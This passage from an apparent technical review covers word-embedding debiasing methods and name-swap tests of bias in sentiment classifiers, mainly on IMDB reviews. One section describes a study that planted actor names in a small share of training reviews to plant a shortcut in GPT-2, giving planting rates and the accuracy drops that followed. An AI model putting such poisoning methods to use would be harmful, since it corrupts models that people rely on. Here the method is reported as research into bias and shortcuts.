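| Average squared component σ | Fraction left, α = 2 | Fraction left, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
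| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Unlike hard debiasing, the formula does not centre the group words, so it also shrinks whatever the groups have in common. For example, a female name could be at (0.8, 0.6) and a male name at (0.8, −0.6), where the first number represents being a name and the second represents gender. With α = 2, the gender component falls to 41% of its value, which reduces the distance between the names from 1.2 to 0.49. The shared component falls further, to 28% of its value.

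The method also has no equalising step, so the damping can change the order of the groups. Schlender and Spanakis found that, among word2vec terms for three religions, those for Islam were the most likely to be predicted negative before damping and the least likely afterwards.

To combine several word lists, Karve and colleagues use a matrix version of the logical operation OR:

C₁ OR C₂ = I − ((I − C₁)⁻¹ + (I − C₂)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

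If both conceptors have the same α, combining them with OR is equivalent to adding their R matrices and computing one conceptor from the sum. If each list alone would reduce the component along a direction to a half, OR reduces it to a third. Each R is an average over its own list, so thousands of names do not outweigh a short list of pronouns, as they would in a single pooled list. Karve and colleagues found that OR generally worked better than pooling, although in one GloVe test it changed the effect size from 0.35 to −0.51, a larger bias in the opposite direction. Popović and colleagues used OR to combine conceptors for gender, race and religion. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) later applied conceptors to models such as BERT and also got its best results with OR, after removing outliers from the word lists.

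### Moving the group words or everything else

A debiasing method can change the effect of swapping two group words by moving those words' vectors. It can also move the vectors of other words in the training reviews, which changes the weights the classifier learns.

SoftWEAT mainly moves the vectors of group words. If the training reviews contain none of the words it moves, and the other vectors keep their lengths, the classifier learns the same weights as before, apart from random variation between training runs. Any systematic change in its predictions then comes from the new vectors of the group words.

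Hard debiasing mainly moves words other than the gendered ones. An equalised pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" is at least as far apart as before, so swapping the two has little effect only if the classifier gives little weight to the gender direction g. The classifier can't learn to use g from neutralised words, because they have no component in that direction. But ordinary reviews also contain words like "he", "she" and "actress", from which it can learn that one gender goes with negative reviews. Removing all such words from the training data would not guarantee a weight of zero, because if the weights start at random values, nothing in the data would correct the one along g. HardWEAT has a similar problem, since a classifier trained without group words has had no training examples at the points on the circles where those words now lie.

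Conceptor debiasing changes both kinds of words, and usually the group words most, because it damps the directions in which those words are strongest. Like whitening, it is reversible. A linear classifier could undo it with larger weights, although a short training run or a penalty on large weights would make this harder. Projecting g out of every word, as Dev and Phillips do, is not reversible, so no choice of weights can bring back the difference between "he" and "she" along g.

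## How a group word changes a predicted sentiment

For a linear classifier on a frozen embedding, a short calculation gives the effect of debiasing on the prediction gap between two group words.

### The prediction gap in a linear classifier

As in the example of Anna and Tom, swapping two group words changes the score only through the part of their difference that lies along the classifier's weights. Let e(a) and e(b) be the vectors of the two words, and let θ be the weights (w in that example). If the classifier adds up the word vectors, then

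score with a − score with b = θ · (e(a) − e(b))

A classifier that averages word embeddings divides the group word's contribution to the sentiment score by the number of words in the review. One that flattens the embeddings uses the weights for the word's position. RNSB, Sweeney and Najafian's measure, scores single words in the same way.

Suppose θ is (1, 2) and e(a) − e(b) is (0.3, 0.4). The scores then differ by 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1. If the review's score is 0 with b, its probability is 0.50 with b and 0.75 with a.

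Now suppose a debiasing method deletes the first coordinate of every vector. The two words still differ by 0.4 in the second coordinate, so their scores differ by 0.8, which is 73% of the original gap. Deleting the second coordinate instead would leave a gap of 0.3, or 27%. The choice of coordinate has much less effect on the distance between the two words in the embedding, which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the first case and to 0.3 in the second.

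Deleting a coordinate can also widen the gap between two words' scores. If the words differ by (0.3, −0.1), the two parts of the score difference partly cancel, leaving 1 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. Without the first coordinate, the difference is −0.2, so the gap is twice as large and the other word scores higher.

The same reasoning covers any method that projects out a direction g of length 1. Projecting g out of both group words lowers the score difference by

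(θ · g) × (g · (e(a) − e(b)))

A measure of embedding bias can pick up the second factor, the distance between the words along g. But a researcher can't determine the first factor, the classifier's reliance on g, from the vectors alone. A gender direction comes from pairs such as "she" and "he", while θ comes from the sentiment labels of reviews, so there is no general reason for the two to be closely aligned.

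All these figures assume that θ stays the same, but in practice a developer trains a new classifier on the debiased vectors, which changes θ. If the deleted first coordinate helped to separate good reviews from bad ones, the new classifier has to rely on the second coordinate for that information. Raising the second coordinate's weight from 2 to 2.75 would bring the score difference back to 1.1, while lowering it to 1 would reduce the difference to 0.4. The 73% is therefore not a forecast of how debiasing affects the gap, which can only be measured by training the new classifier and swapping the words.

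### Names added to IMDB reviews

Packer and colleagues tried such swaps on the IMDB dataset. They imagined a developer, Tia, who has only a few labelled reviews and so relies on a pretrained embedding. To simulate this, they trained a linear classifier on a sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews with each of five embeddings. These were presumably the five they had scored with WEAT in the same article: word2vec, GloVe and three models from TensorFlow Hub, Google's library of ready-made models. A sixth classifier used no pretrained embedding.

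They first compared the classifiers' performance using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive review gets a higher score than a random negative one. Tia would normally pick the embedding that does best on this measure.

The bias test used the 100 shortest reviews from the test set, with "reviewed by" and a name added to the end of each. The African American and European American names came from Caliskan and colleagues' lists, and the common male and female names came from the US Social Security Administration. The test measured the difference in average predicted sentiment between groups of names. A classifier trained on only 2,000 reviews depends a good deal on which reviews it gets, so the procedure was repeated with different subsamples of the training set to produce a distribution of differences for each embedding.

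The added name is the reviewer's, which suits the test because it has no bearing on the film. An actor's name might be relevant, since some actors appear in better films than others. But the test uses the shortest reviews, which makes the effect larger than it would be on a typical review. If the classifier averages word vectors, the added name shifts the score of a 20-word review more than ten times as much as it shifts the score of a review of average length.

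The gaps differed between embeddings, and Packer and colleagues call the choice of embedding a key factor in the associations Tia's classifier will make. They published the distributions as violin plots without a table of values, so the experiment is better evidence that the embeddings differ than of how much.

The classifier without an embedding was the control. From its results, they concluded that the sentiment attached to the names came from the pretrained embeddings and not from the 2,000 labelled reviews. One would expect this from the formula. Without an embedding, each word has its own weight, which the classifier can learn only from reviews that contain the word. Most of the test names are probably rare or absent in 2,000 reviews, so swapping them changes the prediction little. With a pretrained embedding, one set of weights applies to every word. The classifier learns θ from words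 like "wonderful" and "dull", then uses the same θ to score names that never occurred in training. A name whose vector leans slightly towards "dull" lowers the prediction.

Packer and colleagues did not debias any embeddings. The embeddings they compared also differ in source text, vocabulary and number of dimensions, so a smaller gap with one of them may not come from lower embedding bias. Testing debiasing requires comparing the same embedding before and after debiasing, as Popović and colleagues later did with a modified version of this set-up.

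Packer and colleagues suggest mapping all names to a single word as one remedy. Then e(a) equals e(b), and the gap is zero whatever the weights are. This works only for names that the developer has listed, and the classifier can no longer learn anything from actors' names. Packer and colleagues also warn against relying on WEAT here, because a model trained to remove negative associations from the 50 names in one WEAT test would get a low score but would probably keep such associations for other names.

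### Group words in the labelled reviews

The control rules out the labelled reviews as a source of bias only for a small training set and fairly rare names. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested how often a name has to occur before the labels affect it. They cut IMDB reviews down to two sentences around an actor's name. They then planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, putting one actor's name in positive reviews or another's in negative ones, and trained GPT-2, an early large language model, to classify the reviews.

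Adding each name to test reviews of the opposite sentiment lowered accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative reviews. When names were planted in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with the opposing name. When a name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews, and 80% of those reviews shared a label, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

Unlike GPT-2, a classifier on a frozen embedding can't adjust its word vectors during training, but labelled reviews still affect its weights θ. In a linear classifier that averages vectors, each training step on a negative review moves θ away from the review's average vector, which includes the vectors of any names in it. A name that occurs often in negative reviews will tend to get a lower score, and so will other names with similar vectors. Debiasing the embedding doesn't prevent this as long as the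 names still have different vectors.

### Perturbation sensitivity analysis

Packer and colleagues compared the averages of two groups of names. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, wanted to know how much a score varies from one name to the next. Their method takes real sentences that mention a person and replaces the mention with each name on a list. If f(x) is the score of the original sentence x, and f(xₙ) is its score with the name n, the four measures are:

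| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| ScoreSens | Average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all sentences, for one name |
| ScoreDev | Standard deviation of f(xₙ) over all names, averaged over sentences |
| ScoreRange | Highest minus lowest f(xₙ), averaged over sentences |
| LabelDist | Of the sentences that get a certain label with the original wording or with the name, the share that get it with only one of the two, averaged over names |

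ScoreSens has a sign, and subtracting one name's ScoreSens from another's gives the prediction gap between the two names. ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure prediction spread and ignore direction. They can be large when the gap between two groups is zero, as in these invented probabilities of a positive label:

| | Emily | Anne | Aisha | Keisha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
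| Review 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first two names have the same average score as the last two, 0.50 in the first review and 0.80 in the second, so the prediction gap between the groups is zero in both reviews. But ScoreRange is 0.20 and ScoreDev is about 0.075. With a cut-off of 0.5, the name still changes the label of the first review, which is positive with Emily or Aisha and negative with Anne or Keisha.

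Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to four sets of 1,000 online comments, two from Facebook, one from Reddit and one from the fitness site Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures and scored the results with a sentiment model whose scores run from −1 to +1. ScoreDev was between 0.070 and 0.083 for the four sets. ScoreRange was between 0.36 and 0.42, so the choice of name could move an average comment's score by about a fifth of the scale. For example, "I hate Katy Perry" got −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" got −0.60.

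They considered the sentiment model much more sensitive to names than a toxicity model they also tested, which had a ScoreDev of just over 0.02. The sentiment model's figures are more than three times as high, but the toxicity scores run only from 0 to 1, half the range of the sentiment scores. On equal scales, the sentiment model's figures are 1.6 to 1.8 times as high.

These results probably overstate the effect of ordinary first names, because the researchers chose controversial people to bring out strong associations. ScoreRange also tends to grow as the list of names gets longer. Sometimes a name should change the score. For example, Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should have very different scores.

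*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) applies the same idea to 16 large language models. Its tasks include predicting sentiment towards a named politician, country or company. The paper standardises each score by subtracting the mean over all names in the same sentence and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes different sentences comparable but discards the size of the effect, much as the WEAT effect size does.

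### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote their own test sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC). The EEC has 8,640 short sentences built from 11 templates. One template produces "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", where "my dad" or a first name can replace "my mom" and another emotion word can replace "heartbreaking". Four templates have no emotion word. The sentences refer to people by 40 first names, ten for each combination of gender and race (African American or European American), and by 20 pronouns and phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son".

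They ran the corpus through 219 systems that 50 teams had submitted to a competition on emotions in tweets. Of these, 36 predicted valence, which is how positive the writer's state of mind is on a scale from 0 to 1. For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores per system, and for race 144 pairs. They tested whether the mean difference was statistically significant, with a strict threshold because they ran so many tests. The results for valence were:

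| Comparison | No significant difference | Higher for the first group | Higher for the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, male | 5 systems | 22 systems | 9 systems |
| African American, European American | 3 systems | 4 systems | 29 systems |

In the systems with a significant bias, the average differences were 0.03 or less. Individual sentence pairs differed by up to 0.34, and in some systems the highest and lowest gender differences were as much as 0.57 apart.

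Some systems had little gender bias on average but large differences within individual pairs. When predicting anger, the 12 systems with no significant gender difference reacted more strongly to gendered words than the 21 that consistently gave women higher scores. In the 12 systems, the average difference was 0.042 in pairs where the woman scored higher and 0.043 in pairs where the man did. In the 21 systems, these averages were 0.019 and 0.014. The contrast was weaker for valence, with averages of 0.020 and 0.018 in the five systems without a significant difference and 0.023 and 0.013 in the 22 that favoured women.

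The race comparison averages over 20 names on each side before subtracting, so it can't show the spread between individual names. This may partly explain why the race differences within a system were never more than 0.15 apart.

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, warn against treating statistical significance as a measure of bias, since even small differences can be significant if they are consistent. They also found that most existing measures ignore the direction of bias. They recommend using at least one measure based on probabilities together with one based on predicted labels. Probabilities reveal shifts too small to change a label.

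Because the teams used many different algorithms, word lists and embeddings, the competition can't show how much of the bias came from embeddings. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad included one baseline that used only the individual words of the training tweets. Its gender differences varied by 0.09 to 0.2, depending on the task, and its race differences by less than 0.002. This is probably because words such as "she" and "my mom" are common in tweets, while names such as "Latisha" are rare. The baseline's results fit Packer and colleagues' control, but suggest that their conclusion would not hold for more common group words, which a model can learn to associate with sentiment from the labelled texts without any embedding.

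### Test sentences and group labels

The EEC sentences are much simpler than movie reviews. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used test texts built from real IMDB reviews instead. Its program finds a person in a review and changes the name and every pronoun that refers to that person. The researchers trained five BERT-type models on IMDB reviews and counted the pairs of texts that differed only in gender but got different labels. Across the five models, they found 42,349 such pairs with their own texts and 22,942 with the EEC.

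They take the higher count as evidence that their method is better at uncovering bias. But they used 153,866 texts of their own and 8,400 EEC sentences, so the EEC produced about ten times as many changed labels per text. An EEC sentence about a conversation or a market contains no opinion of a film, so the classifier's score is probably close to the boundary between positive and negative, and the sentence has few other words to outweigh the group word. Results from short templates therefore probably exaggerate how often a name would change the label of a full review. The counts also don't show which group received the more positive label, so a model with no average gap between groups could have a high count.

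Labels such as "White" cause a different problem. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, trained language models on 11,855 labelled sentences from movie reviews and tested them on templates with racial adjectives. Most of the models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones significantly more often when the adjective referred to white people than for the average group. The researchers doubt that this is a real bias against white people. They suspect that the models react to unusual phrases like "White president", because American writers rarely mention that someone is white. First names avoid this problem, but names of religions might not, if writers also rarely mention the majority religion.

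The gap also depends on what the model has to predict. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models short biographies that differed only in the name. The models labeled people with Arab names self-disciplined 2.6 percentage points less often than people with white names, but hireable 7.6 points more often. The gap can also change sign between linear classifiers that use the same frozen embedding, because e(a) − e(b) stays the same while each task has its own θ.

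## The direct test: debiased embeddings on IMDB reviews

Popović and colleagues ran the most direct test of debiasing on movie reviews. They trained IMDB classifiers on the same embeddings before and after debiasing and compared how group words changed the predictions. Their own debiasing methods made these changes much less variable. The experiment can't show whether debiasing closes a gap between groups, because there was no clear gap before debiasing.

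### The experiment

Popović and colleagues started with pretrained GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. They debiased them for gender, race and religion together, using male and female words, names typical of black and white people, and words for Islam, Christianity and atheism. For the sentiment test, they compared six versions of each embedding: the original, SoftWEAT with λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, HardWEAT, and Conceptor debiasing with α = 2.

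The classifier was the flattened design with frozen vectors, trained on texts that had at most 50 words and no group words. Popović and colleagues call these texts sentences, but the IMDB labels apply to whole reviews, which average 241 tokens. The paper doesn't specify whether they kept only the shortest reviews or split longer ones and gave each sentence its review's label. Splitting would give far more training data but also some wrong labels, since a positive review can contain negative sentences.

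Popović and colleagues adapted their test from Packer and colleagues, who had added "reviewed by" and a name to each review. Popović and colleagues added only a word, drawn at random from one of two opposing groups, to the end of each test text. They call the difference between the predictions for the two groups the polarity score. This method can produce unnatural text, such as "a wonderful film islam". Asyrofi and colleagues built more natural pairs, in which "Benedetto isn't worth it" becomes "Elaisha isn't worth it" and the pronouns in the rest of the review change too.

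Popović and colleagues repeated the test with 15 classifiers, reshuffling the training and test data. This is a strength of the study because predictions also vary between training runs.

### Bias levels before and after

The bias level is an average of WEAT effect sizes over all pairs of groups and seven pairs of attribute sets. HardWEAT brought it to 0.0 in every case, as its design almost guarantees. Popović and colleagues report these levels for the other methods:

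| Embedding and bias | Original | Conceptor | SoftWEAT, λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| GloVe, race | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GloVe, religion | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| fastText, gender | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
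| fastText, race | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| fastText, religion | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| word2vec, gender | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| word2vec, race | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| word2vec, religion | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

In GloVe, a higher λ always lowered the bias level. In fastText, the lowest levels came at λ = 0.2 or 0.4, and most of the improvement for race had disappeared by λ = 1. A developer therefore can't use the same λ for every embedding.

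Popović and colleagues write that SoftWEAT at λ = 1 reduced bias more than Conceptor debiasing in all but one measurement. In their table, SoftWEAT does better in seven of the nine comparisons, worse on gender in word2vec and equally well on race in fastText.

### The cost in embedding quality

Debiasing can also damage the ordinary meanings of words. To check for this, Popović and colleagues compared the similarity of word pairs in the embedding with human similarity ratings. The first seven rows below give the rank correlation between the two for GloVe, multiplied by 100. The last row is the score on a standard set of analogies.

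| Benchmark | Original | HardWEAT | SoftWEAT, λ = 0.2 | SoftWEAT, λ = 1 | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 76.03 | 63.42 | 75.68 | 71.42 | 68.73 |
| WS | 73.80 | 69.73 | 74.00 | 70.34 | 73.48 |
| RW | 46.15 | 46.09 | 46.15 | 45.94 | 52.45 |
| MEN | 80.13 | 77.52 | 80.34 | 78.74 | 79.99 |
| MTurk | 71.51 | 69.78 | 71.25 | 68.64 | 68.24 |
| SimLex | 40.88 | 40.44 | 41.46 | 42.18 | 47.36 |
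| SimVerb | 28.74 | 28.74 | 28.90 | 29.78 | 36.78 |
| Analogies | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

HardWEAT lost the most, dropping 12.6 points on RG65, which has only 65 word pairs. Several of these pairs include words such as "boy" and "brother", which HardWEAT probably moved to arbitrary positions. It lost much less on most of the other benchmarks, presumably because few of their words are group words. The averages therefore understate the damage to group words, and Popović and colleagues acknowledge that spacing these words equally loses part of their relationship to other words.

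SoftWEAT at λ = 0.2 barely reduced performance. Conceptor debiasing lowered the RG65 score by 7.3 points but raised the RW, SimLex and SimVerb scores by between 6 and 8 points. The gains are less surprising because Liu and colleagues first used conceptors to improve embeddings, not to debias them.

### The effect on predicted sentiment

The paper's sentiment results cover one pair of groups, Christianity and Islam. With the original embeddings, Popović and colleagues found no clear trend in either direction. But the group words strongly influenced individual results, and the polarity scores varied widely in the classifiers based on GloVe and word2vec.

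HardWEAT and SoftWEAT reduced this variance substantially. SoftWEAT with a λ of only 0.1 reduced it by a factor of about 5.45 in GloVe. Conceptor debiasing reduced the variance in word2vec but not in GloVe. Popović and colleagues conclude that debiasing "leads to substantially decreased variance in the predicted polarity".

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a fall in variance by a factor of 5.45 means the standard deviation fell by a factor of 2.33. For example, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would fall to 4.3.

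How much this matters depends on what varied. Suppose each of the 15 classifiers has its own average gap between the two religions, some favouring Christianity and some Islam. These gaps could average zero, but a developer deploys only one classifier, and that one favours a religion. If the gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical classifier has a gap of about 8 points in one direction or the other. With a standard deviation of 4.3 points, this falls to 3.4. If the classifiers vary in this way, debiasing would make the deployed system fairer even though the average gap across all 15 was already zero.

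If the variance instead comes from different texts or different words within the same classifier, debiasing would make the sentiment scores of individual reviews depend less on the group word, but it wouldn't necessarily change how the classifier treats the two religions on average. Popović and colleagues don't separate these sources of variance, so their result is consistent with both explanations.

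The factor of 5.45 is also imprecise. If it compares two sets of 15 independent, normally distributed averages, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 16. A fall this large would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

### Why the experiment can't show a gap closing

Popović and colleagues found no clear prediction gap between Christianity and Islam in the original classifiers, so debiasing had little room to reduce the average gap. A stronger test would start with an embedding and a pair of groups that produce a consistent gap, then measure how much of it remains after debiasing.

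There was no clear trend, but the large spread could have hidden a gap. If the average gap had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across 15 classifiers, its mean would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found average differences of 3 points or less in the sentiment systems they tested, and a gap of that size would probably go unnoticed here. After debiasing, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the threshold would fall to 2.4 points. A 3-point gap could then be detected even if debiasing had not changed it.

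The result for two religions may not carry over to gender and race, where other researchers have most often found consistent differences in sentiment systems. Words for a religion are also more likely than first names to describe what a film is about.

### WEAT scores and prediction spread

In GloVe, the largest drops in WEAT did not go with the largest drops in spread, although one would expect them to if lower embedding bias caused the lower spread. Conceptor debiasing lowered the religion bias level from 0.77 to 0.28 (64%) without the fall in spread. SoftWEAT at λ = 0.2 lowered it only to 0.62 (19%), and the setting that reduced the variance by a factor of 5.45 was weaker still, at λ = 0.1.

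The mismatch is clearer when word2vec is compared with GloVe. After conceptor debiasing, both had a religion bias level of 0.28, but the spread fell only for word2vec. The original embeddings don't follow the expected order either. Popović and colleagues single out GloVe and word2vec for their large variance, although fastText had a higher religion bias level (0.60) than word2vec (0.47).

Part of the mismatch may come from the bias level, which averages 21 effect sizes, one for each combination of three pairs of religions and seven pairs of attribute sets. Only seven of these compare Christianity with Islam, and some of the attributes, such as career and family, have little to do with whether a film is good. A method could therefore lower the average a lot without changing the associations that matter for this test. The effect size comparing Christianity and Islam on pleasantness would be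 a fairer predictor, although it would still ignore vector length.

### Vector length

Vector length might explain the fall in spread better than WEAT does. In GloVe, the spread fell with HardWEAT and SoftWEAT but not with conceptor debiasing. HardWEAT ends by scaling all vectors to length 1, while conceptor debiasing has no such step. SoftWEAT has it as an option, but Popović and colleagues don't report whether they used it in the sentiment test.

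A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Replacing the added word b with a changes the score by θₖ · (e(a) − e(b)), where θₖ stands for the weights at the word's position k. Suppose that these weights vary around zero from one classifier to the next, with the same standard deviation s in every direction. The score difference then has a standard deviation of

s × ‖e(a) − e(b)‖

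The spread of the score difference depends only on the distance between the two words' vectors, not on the words' meanings. Suppose two vectors of length 5 are at an angle of 60°, which puts them 5 apart, and let s be 0.1. The score difference then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a difference of that size changes the predicted probability by about 12 percentage points for a text the classifier is unsure about. Scaling both vectors to length 1 reduces their distance to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.1, or about 2.5 points. This cuts the variance by a factor of 25 but leaves all cosines, and therefore all WEAT scores, unchanged.

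Shortening the vectors from a length of 2.33 to 1 would be enough to reduce the variance by a factor of 5.45. The real effect might be smaller. If the method shortens the vectors of all words, including those in the training texts, the classifier can compensate by learning larger weights. How much it compensates depends on how long it trains.

SoftWEAT is designed to move the group words, but at λ = 0.1 that movement is a less likely explanation. This setting moves each group's average a tenth of the way to its target. If both religions had the same target, the distance between their averages would fall by 10% and its contribution to the variance by 19%, a factor of 1.23. The differences between words of the same religion would stay the same. A factor of 5.45 requires the distances to shrink by 57%, so the two targets would have to be far apart and in just the right directions.

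This explanation is untested, and it doesn't explain why conceptor debiasing, which shrinks vectors only along certain directions, also reduced the spread in word2vec. One useful check would be a control whose vectors are normalised but not moved. Another would be to add pairs of neutral words, such as "table" and "window", to the test texts. If debiasing reduced the spread for these words as much as for the religious words, the removal of religious bias would not be the cause.

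### Weights that never saw a group word

The classifier was trained on texts that contained no group words. If religious words differ from one another mainly along directions in which other words rarely differ, training does little to determine the weights along those directions. Those weights then depend on their random starting values and on which texts happened to be in the training set.

The flattened design makes this worse, because it learns the weights for each position separately. In a classifier that averages word vectors, every word in every text helps determine the same 300 weights. Some of the original spread may therefore come from the classifier's design. An ordinary system trained on hundreds of reviews containing "church", or one that uses the same weights for all positions, might have much less spread for debiasing to remove.

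The added word's position also matters. The flattened design needs inputs of a fixed size, so shorter texts are padded with empty positions. If the padding comes first, the added word is always in the last position and gets the same weights, so within one classifier a given pair of words would shift every text's score by the same amount. If the padding comes last, the added word directly follows the text, so its position varies. In longer texts it would get weights that few training texts were long enough to reach. The paper doesn't specify the order. This explanation is untested too, and both it and the vector-length explanation could be true, since poorly determined weights do more harm when vectors are long.

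A third possibility is that the debiased classifiers were less confident. A classifier that gives every text a probability of 0.5 has no spread, but it is useless. Popović and colleagues report benchmarks for the embeddings but no accuracy for the sentiment classifiers, so their results don't rule this out.

### A second evaluation of the same methods

Schlender and Spanakis (2022) came closest to a replication in *An Evaluation of Multiclass Debiasing Methods on Word Embeddings*, the published version of their study of religious bias. They tested SoftWEAT, Conceptor debiasing and hard debiasing on words for Christianity, Islam and Judaism. They used RNSB, which is based on a small classifier that predicts whether single words are negative, instead of movie reviews, and averaged it over 20 training runs.

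| Embedding and measure | Original | SoftWEAT, λ = 0.5 | Conceptor, α = 10 | Hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, WEAT | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| word2vec, RNSB | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| GloVe, WEAT | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| GloVe, RNSB | 0.260 | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ConceptNet, WEAT | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| ConceptNet, RNSB | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

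SoftWEAT did much worse here than in the original study. In word2vec it lowered the WEAT score by only 20%, while Popović and colleagues reported drops of 60% at λ = 0.4 and 77% at λ = 0.6. In ConceptNet it raised the score. The two studies used different religions and word lists, so the gap isn't strictly a failure to replicate, but it suggests the size of the reduction depends heavily on those choices.

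The ranking of the methods in GloVe also reversed. SoftWEAT had reduced the spread of movie review predictions, and Conceptor debiasing had not. In this study, Conceptor debiasing reduced RNSB almost to zero, while SoftWEAT left a fifth of it. Schlender and Spanakis recommend Conceptor debiasing and suggest that SoftWEAT does worse because it changes only the group words and their neighbours, while the other two methods change the whole vocabulary. The reversal doesn't show that either study was wrong, because Schlender and Spanakis used a much stronger Conceptor setting than Popović and colleagues, and RNSB measures how unequal the groups are, not how much predictions vary between texts.

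Normalising alone, at λ = 0, gave a good RNSB score, which supports the vector length explanation. Higher values of λ tended to make the score slightly worse. At least for this classifier, the benefit came from normalising the vectors, not from moving them away from the stereotype, though nobody has shown the same for movie reviews.

Hard debiasing looked best on WEAT and RNSB, but not on MAC, the mean cosine distance between group words and all attribute words. The ideal MAC is 1, which means the group and attribute words are unrelated on average. In GloVe, hard debiasing reduced the distance from this ideal only from 0.168 to 0.156, while Conceptor debiasing reduced it to 0.0003. The measures also gave conflicting results for ConceptNet, which before debiasing had the highest WEAT score of the three embeddings but by far the lowest RNSB.

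### Later tests on movie reviews

No published study appears to have repeated the IMDB experiment with debiased static embeddings. *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) trained classifiers on debiased vectors using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from movie reviews. It compared the classifiers' accuracy but did not swap group words.

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested gender words on the two-class version of the same collection, using an LSTM with the original GloVe vectors. They suspected that ordinary test sets contain too few suitable sentences to reveal a bias. For pairs of gendered words such as "he" and "she", they selected the sentences in which swapping the words changed the predicted probability by less than half a percentage point. They found 34 such sentences across all pairs, including only two for "actor" and "actress".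 They then created variants of these sentences by replacing up to three other words with alternatives that a language model rated as natural.

The average difference slightly favoured "actor" on the two original sentences, but favoured "actress" on 141,780 variants. The original sentences were chosen because their differences were close to zero, so this reversal is not very surprising. However, most of the other pairs also had a noticeable gap on the variants in favour of the female word, which matched the results on the full test set. A classifier can therefore have a consistent gap that doesn't show up in a particular set of test sentences. This is another reason not to treat the lack of a trend between Christianity and Islam as proof that the classifiers treated them equally.

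Jentzsch and Turan also used the IMDB dataset, with BERT-type models. They made a male and a female version of every test review by changing all the gender words, using lists of 5, 17 or 341 word pairs. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models under nine conditions, which produced 63 classifiers. Of these, 57 had a statistically significant bias, 41 in favour of the male version and 16 in favour of the female one.

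Changing the gender words had a small effect, moving the predicted probability by an average of 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, ignoring direction, depending on the classifier. For one of the classifiers based on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, predictions moved by an average of 0.93 points, but these shifts almost cancelled out, leaving a gap of 0.02 points. Popović and colleagues had found the same pattern.

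Jentzsch and Turan also removed gender words from the training reviews, much as Popović and colleagues had excluded group words. In most cases this made little difference, and they concluded that the bias came mainly from the pretrained models. This supports looking for the source of the bias in the pretrained vectors, at least for gender. But they report only one classifier for each combination of model and condition. In one ALBERT model, removing 17 pairs of gender words changed a gap of 1.3 points in favour of men into one of 0.3 points in favour of women. Without repeated runs like those of Popović and colleagues, it isn't clear how much of such a change comes from removing the words and how much from retraining. They did not test debiased models, but suggested this as a next step.

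## Correcting the embedding, the classifier or the text

Swapping two group words a and b changes a linear classifier's score by θ · (e(a) − e(b)), where θ is the classifier's weights and e(a) and e(b) are the word vectors. Debiasing an embedding changes e(a) and e(b). A developer can also change θ, or edit the text so that it no longer contains a or b. Popović and colleagues debiased the embedding of a movie review classifier, and Jentzsch and Turan edited the reviews. Most other experiments score single words or very short sentences, where a name has much more influence than in a full review.

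### Switching to a debiased embedding

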